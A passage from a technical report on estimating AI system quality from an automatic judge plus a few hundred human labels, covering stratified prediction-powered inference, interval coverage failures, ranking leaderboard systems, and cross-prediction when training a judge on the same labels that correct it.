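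Learned quotas probably make the problem worse. If the five or so pilot labels in a bin happen to vary little, the bin gets few later labels. Those few are also likely to agree, so the estimated variance is small, but the estimate jumps when one of them disagrees.

Pooling takes the ordinary average of all the labels in a stratum. This average is biased under learned quotas, so its intervals are off-centre as well as too narrow. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by correcting the width first and then subtracting the measured bias.

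| Interval | Coverage with composite | Coverage with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated variance | 84.97–92.99% | 75.24–91.22% |
| Reference variance | 93.97–95.20% | 86.76–95.06% |
| Reference variance, bias removed | No bias to remove | 94.74–95.24% |

For the worst system, pooling had coverage of 86.76% even with the right width. A normally distributed estimate would have about that coverage if its bias were 0.8 standard errors. An evaluator cannot make either repair in a real audit, because both require the complete labels.

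Less extreme quotas reduced the shortfall. These are the ranges for ordinary pooled intervals:

| Rule for the later quotas | Coverage across the 19 systems |
|---|---|
| Judge's confidence only | 93.75–95.08% |
| Learned from the pilot | 75.24–91.22% |
| Average of learned and proportional | 92.17–94.02% |
| Average of learned and confidence-based | 88.09–93.54% |

The rule in the last row had the lowest squared error for most systems, so an evaluator who chose a design by squared error alone would get misleading intervals.

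Intervals can also fail without a pilot. With 100 labels and quotas fixed in advance from the judge's confidence, coverage for the Post + reranking system was 85.53%. The judge's overconfidence left this system's top bin with five labels out of 250, so with 100 labels the bin probably had close to the minimum of two. At the bin's acceptance rate of 77%, two labels agree about 65% of the time. When they agree, the bin adds nothing to the estimated variance, although it contributes much of the true variance.

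Proportional quotas are safer, but fitting a separate correction weight in each bin still lowers coverage. On the preference data, with labels for a quarter of the items, Liu and colleagues found these ranges:

| Score bins per group | Coverage with a separate weight in each bin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.50–95.42% |
| 5 | 93.70–94.90% |
| 10 | 92.42–93.68% |

With ten bins per group, each bin had about 13 to 24 labels on average. The evaluator uses the same labels to fit each weight and to measure its errors, so the errors look smaller than they are. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows the same effect in simulations that fit a whole prediction model to the labels. With 200 labels, the ordinary intervals had 87.1% coverage. A variance formula that accounts for the fitting raised coverage to 94.2% without changing the estimates.

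### Fewer strata and larger quotas

Merging strata is the simplest remedy, and it seems to work in the preference results, where using five bins instead of ten raised coverage by roughly one percentage point. Merging also loses little precision, since five bins capture nearly all of the gain from stratifying by score.

Liu and colleagues suggest either merging sparse strata or giving them more labels, then checking coverage again. An evaluator with a fully labelled earlier audit can check coverage by repeatedly drawing samples of the planned size from it and counting how often each sample's interval contains the audit's known average.

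A minimum quota makes identical labels less likely, but how large it must be depends on the acceptance rate:

| Labels in the stratum | Chance that all are acceptable, true rate 90% | Chance that all are acceptable, true rate 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |

The minimum of 50 labels per stratum that Martinon and colleagues recommend would therefore work well at an acceptance rate of 90% and less well at 98%. A stratum with a rate of 98% has little variance, so estimating it as zero does limited harm if other strata vary more. The problem is worst when failures are rare in every stratum. If 1% of all answers fail, a sample of 100 labels has a 37% chance of containing no failures, with or without strata, and the interval then has zero width.

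The published simulations do not test the threshold of 50 either. GLIDE's coverage check for StratPPI used at least 100 labels in every stratum, and Martinon and colleagues report checking their small-sample method with 500 labels in each run.

Survey statisticians also widen intervals from small strata by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution. If $v_h$ is stratum $h$'s contribution to the estimated variance, Satterthwaite's approximation gives the degrees of freedom as

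$$\nu = \frac{\bigl(\sum_h v_h\bigr)^2}{\sum_h v_h^2/(n_h-1)}.$$

Ten strata with two labels each and equal contributions to the variance give $\nu = 10$ and a multiplier of 2.23. If one stratum with five labels dominates, $\nu$ is close to 4 and the multiplier is about 2.78. The larger multiplier helps when the variance estimates are noisy, but it can't correct an estimate of zero, because a stratum with identical labels drops out of both sums.

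### Bootstrap and other intervals

For strata with fewer than 50 labels, Martinon and colleagues recommend a bootstrap method called Predict-Then-Debias. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, developed its intervals. For a mean, the estimate has the same form as PPI++. To get a 95% interval in a stratified audit, a computer:

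1. redraws items at random within each stratum, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all;
2. recalculates the estimate, keeping the judge's weight fixed;
3. repeats this many times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

The method needs no variance formula, which makes it convenient for regression coefficients and other complicated quantities. Its intervals can also be asymmetric. But Kluger and colleagues prove its validity only for large samples. One of their examples, a regression of house prices, had complete measurements for 1,500 of 40,000 records, far more than the five labels a small stratum might have.

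In their experiments, coverage was slightly lower when they estimated a full matrix of tuning weights for several regression coefficients at once, especially in the stratified and clustered experiments. They suspect that there were too many weights for the effective amount of data, and recommend a simpler set. Fitting a separate $\lambda_h$ in each of many small strata risks the same problem.

The bootstrap cannot recover variation that the sample missed. If a stratum's five labels are all 1, every resampled label is also 1. With so few labels, the bootstrap also tends to give narrower intervals than the normal approximation. When each resample has $n_h$ labels, the bootstrap variance of the mean human label is $(n_h-1)/n_h$ times the usual estimate, which is half with two labels and 80% with five. Switching from the normal interval to this bootstrap could therefore lower coverage in the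 strata where it needs to improve.

*Empirical Likelihood Meets Prediction-Powered Inference* (Wang, Wen and Zou, 2025) weights the labelled items unequally so that the predictions on them match the predictions on the larger sample. The interval contains the values of the mean that reasonably even weights can produce. In the paper's simulations and applications, these intervals were shorter and kept their nominal coverage. But the theory is again for large samples, and if five labels all equal 1, every weighted average of them is also 1.

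A guarantee at every sample size is possible if the evaluator gives up on estimating the variance. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, requires only that labels lie between 0 and 1. For the stratified human mean with quotas fixed in advance, it gives a 95% interval with half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2}\sum_h\frac{w_h^2}{n_h}}.$$

Under proportional allocation the sum is $1/n$, so the half-width is 0.068 with 400 labels, even if every stratum has only two. The company's ordinary unstratified interval from human labels alone has a half-width of 0.049, and Hoeffding's interval would need about 770 labels to match it. Hoeffding's interval is also no narrower when the labels within each stratum are alike, so it loses the precision that stratification was meant to gain.

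### Bayesian intervals

In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) instead estimate stratified means by starting with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity before seeing the labels, and updating it with the data. They then draw 10,000 values of each quantity, combine each set of draws into an overall mean, and take the middle 95% of these means as the interval.

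For an acceptance rate, the prior is the Beta(½, ½) distribution, which allows any rate between 0 and 1. After five acceptable answers out of five, this prior gives an interval from 0.62 to almost 1, which is much more sensible than an interval of zero width.

The result is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the unknown mean, given the prior and the data. A 95% confidence interval must contain the true mean in 95% of repeated samples, whatever the true value is. A credible interval can contain it less often than that for some true values if it contains it more often for others.

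Hofer and colleagues checked this in simulations where the strata were a judge's yes and no verdicts. They took 20 sets of true values for which the interval had missed and generated 1,000 new datasets from each. The interval missed 3.7% to 5.4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Each dataset had 100 to 500 human labels across only two strata.

They also tested five score bins with 300 labels on the Seahorse summaries and AttributedQA, and coverage was above 95%. This test was too easy because, for each AttributedQA system, they drew the 300 labels from only 1,000 and treated the average of the 1,000 as the truth, but computed the intervals as if the labels came from a much larger population. Even an ordinary interval from human labels alone would have about 98% coverage under those conditions. Coverage was still only 86% to 92% for the method that used the same labels to choose both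 the boundaries and the number of strata.

A prior can badly bias the combined estimate when there are many tiny strata. Suppose 40 equal strata have two labels each, and people accept 90% of the answers in every stratum. The Beta(½, ½) prior pulls each stratum's estimate towards 50%, and these shifts don't cancel because they are all in the same direction. The combined estimate would centre on about 77%, and the upper end of a typical interval would be near 83%, so the interval would almost always miss the true 90%. The ordinary stratified human mean doesn't have this bias, and its variance estimate would be fairly stable because 40 strata contribute equally. Bayesian intervals are better suited to a few strata with lopsided labels than to many strata with very few labels.

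### Choosing the best system

Evaluators often want to know which of several systems is best, but a design that estimates each system more accurately can be worse at identifying the best one. Liu and colleagues used AttributedQA to compare proportional quotas with quotas based on the judge's confidence. They gave each of the 19 systems 250 labels, estimated its quality with the stratified human mean, and picked the system with the highest estimate.

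Confidence-based quotas reduced squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but they led to the wrong choice of system in 2.79% of simulated evaluations, compared with 0.93% under proportional quotas. With 100 labels per system, the error rates were 14.21% under confidence-based quotas and 10.10% under proportional quotas.

A ranking depends on the differences between estimates. For systems $j$ and $k$,

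$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_j-\hat\theta_k) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_j)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_k)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_j,\hat\theta_k).$$

The covariance matters because Liu and colleagues test the systems on shared questions. If a sample contains unusually easy questions, both systems look better than they are, and much of this error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one estimate from the other. Suppose two estimates have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. New quotas that cut each variance by 10% but reduce the correlation to 0.4 would increase the variance of the difference by 8%.

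Across the leaderboard, confidence-based quotas similarly raised the average variance of a difference by about 12%, and the loss of covariance accounted for about 80% of that rise. Mistakes about the winner, however, came mainly from a worse estimate of the winner's own score. The best system, RTR + reranking, had a true score of 0.714, ahead of RTR-10 at 0.655 and RTR-12 at 0.633. Confidence-based quotas improved the estimates of 13 systems but increased the squared error of the winner's estimate by 51%. Lost covariance explained only 9% of the increase in variance when comparing the winner with RTR-10, and 22% when comparing it with RTR-12.

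When Liu and colleagues instead sampled questions independently for each system, they made the correct choice less often under both designs, 96.04% of the time with confidence-based quotas and 98.04% with proportional ones. Sharing questions across systems thus halved the error rate under proportional quotas without using more labels.

Designs with a pilot did surprisingly well. In this table, an inverted pair is two systems that the evaluation ranked in the wrong order, and the last column shows the average share of the true top three systems that the evaluation identified.

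| Design, 250 labels per system | Inverted pairs | Best system chosen | Top three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6.68% | 99.07% | 96.16% |
| Confidence-based | 6.85% | 97.21% | 94.49% |
| Confidence-based after a proportional pilot, pooled | 6.41% | 98.67% | 96.08% |
| Learned, pooled | 6.43% | 99.30% | 94.21% |
| Average of learned and proportional, pooled | 6.27% | 99.29% | 96.25% |
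| Average of learned and confidence-based, pooled | 5.99% | 99.40% | 95.86% |

Learned quotas with pooling chose the best system slightly more often than proportional sampling did, even though they nearly doubled the squared error of the winner's estimate. This may be due to bias, because pooling gives extra weight to perfect pilot results. It would therefore overrate a strong system, which makes the system's estimate less accurate but helps it rank first. This advantage might not carry over to another leaderboard, and proportional sampling already chose the wrong system less than 1% of the time.

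An evaluator who mainly wants to compare two systems can estimate their difference directly. Hofer and colleagues treated each AttributedQA question as a win, loss or tie between two systems, and stratified the questions by the outcome the automatic scores predicted. They tested the method on 59 pairs of systems that the complete human labels showed to differ. With 100 human-labelled comparisons, an ordinary paired test detected the difference in 54% of the pairs and the stratified method in 76%. With 200, the figures were 79% and 94%.

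## Training a judge on the same labels that correct it

Refining the strata and quotas makes better use of a judge without making it more accurate. The company's judge is useless on advice, and the obvious remedy is to train a better one on human verdicts. But the company has only 400 human verdicts, and it also needs them to correct whichever judge it uses.

Suppose the company fine-tunes a language model on all 400 labels until it reproduces every one. The rectifier and its estimated variance are then both zero, which leaves only the pool term of the PPI variance, $\operatorname{Var}(f)/N$. If the model accepts about half of the 200,000 transcripts, the 95% interval has a half-width of 0.002, compared with 0.049 for human labels alone. But the model's acceptance rate could be ten percentage points too high on transcripts outside its training data, and the interval would not reflect this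 error.

### How much coverage label reuse costs

Few models memorise their training labels perfectly, but partial memorising also makes intervals too narrow. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, measured the effect with house prices at 46,418 locations. They used PPI++ to estimate the four coefficients, including the intercept, of a regression of price on income, night-time lights and road length. The predictions came from XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

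Each run had 1,000 labels for the correction and a separate set for training. One version trained XGBoost only on the separate set, and the other trained it on both. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals over 200 runs, as a range across the four coefficients.

| Separate training labels | XGBoost trained on the separate set only | XGBoost trained on both sets |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 91.5–94.5% | 91.5–93.0% |
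| 4,600 | 89.5–91.5% | 70.0–92.5% |
| 1,000 | 88.0–95.0% | 47.0–88.0% |

In the bottom row, half of the training labels in the second version were also correction labels. The intervals were about a third as wide as with separate training, and three of the four coefficients had coverage between 47% and 54%. With 23,000 separate labels, the reused labels made up 4% of the training data and did no visible harm.

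When XGBoost trained on both sets, PPI++, which tunes λ, had exactly the same coverage as plain PPI in every case, because the overfitted scores also determined λ.

### Setting labels aside for training

The company can avoid this problem by training on $s$ of its labels and correcting with the other $n-s$. The estimate is then unbiased, and with a large pool its variance is $\operatorname{Var}(Y-f^{(s)})/(n-s)$, where $f^{(s)}$ is the judge after training on $s$ labels. Increasing $s$ reduces the numerator but also the denominator.

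Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, show that such a split beats the plain average of all $n$ labels exactly when

$$R^2(s) = 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f^{(s)})}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} > \frac{s}{n}.$$

A company that trains its judge on half its labels therefore needs the judge to explain more than half the variance in human verdicts to match the precision of averaging all the labels without a judge.

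To find the best split, Ye and colleagues assume that the error variance falls along a curve $as^{-\alpha}+b$, as losses in machine learning often do. They tested this on wine reviews, predicting critics' ratings from the text with a small neural network on top of a text-embedding model. The fitted curve, $11.06\,s^{-0.318}+2.17$, implies that 10.3% of a 10,000-label budget should go to training, and in their tests the intervals were narrowest at 10%. Across their experiments, the method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average for the same accuracy.

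Ye and colleagues also trained the judge to minimise the variance of its errors, instead of the usual mean squared error. Mean squared error penalises a constant error, such as scoring every item two points too high, but the rectifier removes that error without adding variance. This change reduced the variance of the final estimate by a further 22% to 42%, depending on the budget.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found a larger best share for training. With 1,000 human survey responses and a language model that imitated respondents, the best trade-off between bias and precision came from using 20–40% of the responses for training and keeping the other 60–80% for correction. Part of the difference is due to the budget, since the best training share falls with more labels. On the wine curve, it is about 16% for 400 labels and 14% for 1,000. The rest presumably reflects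 the task and the model.

Even the best split wastes information. On the wine curve, the best split of 400 labels uses 62 to train the judge and 338 to correct it, so the judge remains poorly trained and the correction has 62 fewer labels.

### Cross-prediction

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Cross-prediction-powered inference*, found a way to use every label for both purposes. The evaluator:

1. divides the $n$ labelled items at random into $K$ folds of equal size;
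2. for each fold $k$, trains a model $f^{(k)}$ on the labels in all the other folds;
3. scores the items in fold $k$ with $f^{(k)}$ and subtracts these scores from the human labels;
4. scores the unlabelled pool with all $K$ models and averages the scores;
5. adds the average difference from step 3 to the average score from step 4.

Writing $I_k$ for the items in fold $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{CP}} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f^{(k)}(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in I_k}\bigl(Y_i-f^{(k)}(X_i)\bigr).$$

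With ten folds, each model trains on 360 of the company's 400 labels, and all 400 still contribute to the correction.

The proof that this is unbiased looks at one model at a time. The labels in fold $k$ played no part in training $f^{(k)}$, so an item from that fold and an item from the unlabelled pool are both new draws from the same source. The model's expected score is therefore the same for both. Calling it $m_k$,

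$$E[\hat\theta_{\text{CP}}] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n}{K}\bigl(E[Y]-m_k\bigr) = E[Y].$$

The proof holds however accurate the models are. The models share most of their training data, so their errors are related, but the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent. The dependence does complicate the variance, and a valid interval also requires training to be reasonably stable.

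The training procedure can be almost anything, including fine-tuning an existing model, but it has to include every choice that depends on the labels. Song and colleagues warn that preprocessing, feature selection and tuning must stay inside the training folds. For a language-model judge, the same applies to picking a prompt or deciding when to stop training. If the company tried twenty prompts on all 400 labels and then cross-fitted the best one, some of the reuse problem would return.

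The pool average should exclude the labelled transcripts, because most of the models were trained on each one. When 400 of the 200,000 transcripts are labelled, excluding them makes almost no difference.

Computation can be a bigger obstacle, because with ten folds the company has to train ten judges and score the pool with each, producing about two million scores. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which estimates regressions from text, uses a method that needs fewer scores. It divides the whole corpus, including unlabelled texts, into five folds, and each model scores only the texts in its own held-out fold. Every text then gets one score, from a model trained without that text's label. The company could do the same and keep the total at 200,000 scores. The estimate stays unbiased because a random tenth of the pool has the same expected average score as the whole.

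The next table shows how accurate a newly trained judge would need to be to match the per-label variance of 0.199 that PPI++ achieves with the company's existing judge. The variance for cross-prediction is approximated as the error variance on held-out items divided by $n$.

| Design | Labels each judge trains on | Labels in the correction | Error variance needed | $R^2$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
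| Half for training | 200 | 200 | 0.100 | 0.60 |
| A tenth for training | 40 | 360 | 0.179 | 0.28 |
| Cross-prediction, ten folds | 360 | 400 | 0.199 | 0.20 |

Cross-prediction has the easiest target and the most training data. If the wine curve applied, cross-prediction's variance with 400 labels would be about 36% lower than the best split's.

### A worked case with six labels

A small example shows where reusing labels goes wrong. An existing judge gives six labelled items the verdicts 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the human labels are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The judge gives verdict 1 to 60% of the items in the unlabelled pool. "Training" here means replacing each verdict with the average human label of the training items that share it.

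If the evaluator trains on all six items, verdict 1 becomes 2/3 and verdict 0 becomes 1/3. The pool average is $0.6 \times 2/3 + 0.4 \times 1/3 = 0.533$.

For cross-fitting, the folds are items {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}. Holding out items 1 and 4 leaves each verdict with one training label of 1 and one of 0, so both verdicts become 0.5. The same happens when items 2 and 5 are held out. When items 3 and 6 are held out, the remaining human labels agree with every verdict, so a verdict of 1 stays 1 and a verdict of 0 stays 0. The three models' pool averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which again average 0.533.

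| Item | Verdict | Human label | Score, all labels reused | Error | Score, cross-fitted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

The errors sum to zero in both cases, so both rectifiers are zero and both estimates are 0.533. But the mean squared error is 0.22 with reused labels and 0.50 with cross-fitting, so an interval based on the reused labels would be about a third narrower.

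The difference arises because each label influences its own item's score. When item 3 is in the training data, its label lowers the score for verdict 1 from 1 to 0.67, which shrinks the item's error. Cross-fitting removes this influence. Compared with the human labels' variance of 0.25, the errors from reusing labels make the trained judge look slightly helpful, while the cross-fitted errors make a judge trained on four labels look worse than no judge.

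Chance exaggerates the contrast in this example. If the true acceptance rates for the two verdicts were 2/3 and 1/3, the estimated mean squared error would average 0.15 with reused labels and 0.33 with cross-fitting. A judge trained on all six labels would have an error of about 0.30 on new items, so cross-fitting slightly overestimates the error, while reuse underestimates it by about half.

This training fits only two averages, and reusing 400 labels to fit them would understate the error by about half a percent. Reuse is much more dangerous in fine-tuning because it adjusts far more numbers than there are labels.

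### Tests against data splitting

Zrnic and Candès first tested cross-prediction on simulated data, against data splitting and against using the human labels alone. The label $Y$ had mean 4 and variance 4, and two features explained none, half or all of that variance. The data had 10,000 unlabelled items and between 100 and 1,000 labelled ones. Cross-prediction and data splitting both used XGBoost to make predictions. Cross-prediction used ten folds, and data splitting trained on half the labels and used plain PPI on the rest.

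All three methods had roughly the intended 90% coverage, and cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than splitting in every setting. But when the features explained nothing, using human labels alone gave the narrowest intervals. The pattern was the same for the 75th percentile of $Y$ and for a regression coefficient.

They then used three fully labeled real datasets. In each of 100 trials, they revealed some labels at random and hid the rest.

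| Dataset | Items | Labels revealed | Target | Model | Folds | Share used for training in the splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon deforestation | 3,192 | 319 to 957 | Share of sites deforested | Boosted trees that adjust an existing forest-cover predictor | 10 | 10% |
| Californian census survey | 377,575 | 10% to 30% | Regression of income on age and sex | XGBoost with 17 variables | 5 | 20% |
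| Galaxy images | 167,434 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Share of spiral galaxies | Fine-tuned image network | 3 | 10% |

Coverage was again satisfactory, and cross-prediction had the narrowest intervals on all three. On the census data, splitting gave wider intervals than using human labels alone, so training a model helped there only with cross-fitting.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues had earlier reported that PPI needed 21 deforestation labels instead of 35, but they did not count the labels used to train the model, which Zrnic and Candès include in their Amazon result.

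They also measured the standard deviation of each end of the interval across trials, which shows how much the interval might have changed with another random draw of labels. These are the results for the smallest number of labels in each problem, with the lower end first and the upper end second.

| Problem | Human labels only | Data splitting | Cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mean, features explain nothing | 0.212, 0.209 | 0.384, 0.400 | 0.269, 0.270 |
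| Simulated mean, features explain half | 0.191, 0.189 | 0.275, 0.268 | 0.177, 0.190 |
| Simulated mean, features explain everything | 0.214, 0.210 | 0.105, 0.106 | 0.059, 0.061 |
| Deforestation | 0.0195, 0.0232 | 0.0200, 0.0240 | 0.0158, 0.0182 |
| Census | 14.5, 15.6 | 13.1, 13.9 | 11.3, 12.2 |
| Galaxies | 0.0037, 0.0038 | 0.0036, 0.0037 | 0.0029, 0.0029 |

With 100 trials, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 7%, so the small differences between splitting and using human labels alone could easily be due to chance. Cross-prediction's advantage on the real data is about 20% in each case, which is harder to attribute to chance. Splitting adds variation because the result depends on which labels happen to go into training. Cross-prediction averages over several models, so its result depends less on any one division of the labels.

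The comparison somewhat favors cross-prediction, because Zrnic and Candès fixed the splitting shares at 10%, 20% or 50% rather than looking for the best one. With only 100 labels, training on half of them leaves only 50 for inference and doesn't help when the features explain nothing. A better share would have narrowed the gap.

### Two shortcuts that lose coverage

Cross-prediction trains several models and then corrects them. Zrnic and Candès tried skipping each of these steps on the deforestation data.

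The first keeps the folds but drops the correction, so the estimate is the average score that the $K$ models give the pool. Coverage fell badly because the interval reflects only the variation of scores across the pool and leaves out any error the models share.

The second shortcut keeps the correction but drops the folds, so one model trains on all the labels and the same labels correct it, as in the six-item example. Coverage fell less than with the first shortcut, and the shortfall shrank with more labels but remained significant. Both shortcuts gave narrower intervals than cross-prediction, so an evaluator who compared methods by width would have preferred them.

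Reusing labels reduced coverage much less here than in the house-price experiment, where coverage fell to about half. This is probably because the boosted trees only adjusted an existing forest-cover predictor and had less opportunity to memorise labels. An evaluator can't easily tell in advance how much a model will memorise, which is a good reason to use folds even when reuse might be harmless.

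### When the trained judge is useless

In the simulation with uninformative features, the interval endpoints from cross-prediction had about 64% more variance than those from human labels alone. XGBoost fit the noise in 90 training labels, so its scores varied in ways unrelated to $Y$ and added noise to the estimate.

Song and colleagues found a similar problem in the house-price data. With 1,000 labels and five folds, they trained XGBoost on income, night-time lights and road length, the three variables already in the regression. The intervals from cross-prediction were about as wide as those from labels alone, and sometimes wider. The cross-prediction intervals became much narrower when they also gave XGBoost a simulated variable that closely tracked price.

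The remedy is the tuning weight that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in PPI++. Sifaou and Simeone (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems*, added it to cross-prediction. For a mean, their estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda} = \bar Y_n + \lambda\left[\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f^{(k)}(\tilde X_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in I_k} f^{(k)}(X_i)\right].$$

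At λ = 1 this is cross-prediction, and at λ = 0 it is the average of all $n$ human labels. The bracket has mean zero for the same reason as before, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. In large samples the best weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\bar f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average model, the one that would result from averaging the predictions of many models with independent training sets of $n-n/K$ labels. This is the PPI++ formula with $\bar f$ in place of the fixed judge.

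Because $\bar f$ cannot be observed directly, Sifaou and Simeone approximate it by training extra models on random subsets of the labels. They estimate the covariance only from items outside each model's training subset, then restrict the weight to values between 0 and 1.

The six-item example shows why the covariance has to come from held-out items. The reused scores have a covariance of 0.028 with the human labels and a variance of 0.028, so for a large pool the estimated weight is exactly 1. This happens however poor the judge is, because fitting averages to the labels always makes the slope of label on score equal to 1. The same effect probably explains why PPI++ did no better than plain PPI when Song and colleagues reused labels. The cross-fitted scores have a covariance of −0.083 with the labels, so using them to set the weight would give λ = 0 after the restriction and return the estimate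 to the human average of 0.5.

Sifaou and Simeone tested tuned cross-prediction on the same kind of simulated data, using five folds and random forests, which also combine many decision trees. They averaged the squared error over 300 trials.

| Share of variance the features explain | Result for tuned cross-prediction |
|---|---|
| 25% | Close to human labels alone, better than untuned cross-prediction |
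| 40% | Better than both |
| 75% | About the same as untuned cross-prediction, much better than human labels alone |

One test with real data used a model trained to locate a device inside a building from the strength of Wi-Fi signals. Tuned cross-prediction had the lowest error, and its advantage over the untuned version was largest when labels were few. Data splitting did worse than using labels alone, even with tuning. One reason may be that tuning can't recover the labels set aside for training. At λ = 0, tuned data splitting uses only the labels it kept for correction, which were half of the total in these tests, while tuned cross-prediction uses all of them.

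These tests reported error but not interval coverage. The estimated weight has sampling error, as in PPI++, so tuned cross-prediction can still do slightly worse than human labels alone when labels are few. But the possible loss is much smaller than with a fixed weight of 1, so an evaluator who trains a judge on a few hundred labels has little reason not to tune the weight.

### Fine-tuned language-model judges

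The evidence for cross-prediction comes mostly from decision trees and image networks. There is little published evidence on using it to fine-tune a language model that judges AI outputs, and the closest recent work differs in important ways.

Ye and colleagues come closest to the full method. Their main experiments use a single split, but they also combined their approach with cross-fitting. Minimising the variance of the errors again worked better than minimising the mean squared error. However, their model predicts wine critics' ratings, and in the main experiments only the small network on top of the embeddings learns from the labels. They fine-tuned a generative language model only as a robustness check.

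*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a cross-fitting algorithm and a large-sample theorem for its own estimator, which also corrects for differences between the labelled items and the target population. *Beyond Hard Labels* trains a separate model on the human labels without changing the language model. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) cross-fits only a remapping of the judge's scores.

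The missing experiment would fine-tune a judge on a few hundred human verdicts, once per fold, and check how often the resulting intervals contain the true average. The galaxy test is the closest substitute because every layer of a large pretrained network was fine-tuned in it, but its smallest run used 10,000 labels, 25 times as many as the company has. Fine-tuning on 360 labels may produce quite different judges from one fold to the next, which would make the estimate less precise and its interval less reliable.

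If the company has human labels from an earlier audit, it should train the judge on those first. They are independent of the 400 new labels, so one fine-tuned judge is enough, ordinary PPI++ applies, and all 400 labels can be used in the correction. The assistant and its users may have changed since that audit, but this would only make the judge less accurate, and the new labels would still correct its bias.

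## Conditions for a valid cross-fitted interval

Cross-prediction gives an unbiased estimate, but the company also needs to know how far it is likely to be from the truth. With a judge fixed in advance, the 400 human-minus-judge differences are independent, so the variance of their average is the variance of one difference divided by 400. Cross-fitting breaks this independence. With ten folds, any two trained judges share 320 of their 360 training labels, and each label affects the scores of the 360 transcripts in the other nine folds. An unusual label can push many differences in the same direction, and the usual formula would leave out the extra variance this causes.

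### The stability condition

Zrnic and Candès prove that this dependence becomes negligible in large samples if training is stable. Their condition compares each trained judge with the average model $\bar f(x) = E[f^{(1)}(x)]$, which averages the scores of judges trained on many independent sets of $n-n/K$ labels. Let

$$v = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(f^{(1)}(X)-\bar f(X)\mid f^{(1)}\bigr)$$

be the variance, across transcripts, of the gap between one trained judge and the average model. The condition is that

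$$E\bigl[\sqrt{K v}\,\bigr] \to 0 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty.$$

If the number of folds stays fixed, it is enough for $v$ to shrink to zero at any rate.

The average model does not have to be accurate. If training always produces a judge that accepts long answers and rejects short ones, $v$ is small and the interval is valid, though it may be wide. A trained judge can also score every answer higher than the average model does by a constant amount, because a constant gap has no variance. The constant cancels because the same judge scores both the pool and its held-out fold.

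### Replacing ten judges by one

Suppose that training is stable, that $n/N$ approaches a limit, and that the two variances below do not shrink to zero. Then for large samples

$$\frac{\hat\theta_{\text{CP}}-E[Y]}{\sqrt{\bar\sigma_\Delta^2/n+\bar\sigma^2/N}} \;\to\; \mathcal N(0,1), \qquad \bar\sigma_\Delta^2=\operatorname{Var}(Y-\bar f(X)),\quad \bar\sigma^2=\operatorname{Var}(\bar f(X)).$$

The denominator is the standard error PPI would have with $\bar f$ as its judge, so a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times an estimate of that standard error.

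To see why, write $d_k = f^{(k)}-\bar f$ for the gap between judge $k$ and the average model. The cross-prediction estimate equals the PPI estimate that uses $\bar f$, plus

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} d_k(\tilde X_j)-\frac{K}{n}\sum_{i\in I_k} d_k(X_i)\Bigr).$$

The average model is a fixed function, so the central limit theorem applies to the PPI part. Each bracket in the remainder is the difference between a judge's average gap on the pool and its average gap on the fold held out from its training. The two averages have the same expected value, so the bracket has mean zero. A fold contains $n/K$ items, so the bracket's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{Kv/n}$. The average of $K$ brackets has a standard deviation no larger than this, even if their errors all have the same sign. Multiplying by $\sqrt n$, to match the scale of the PPI part, gives $\sqrt{Kv}$, which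 goes to zero under the stability condition. Zrnic and Candès adapted this argument from *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to the error rate that cross-validation estimates.

The bound is pessimistic. With ten folds and $v = 0.01$, it is 0.32, which is not small compared with the main part's standard deviation of 0.45. But if the brackets were uncorrelated, they would add only about $v$ to the per-label variance, which would raise a variance of 0.199 by only 5%.

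### Regression, leave-one-out folds and fine-tuned judges

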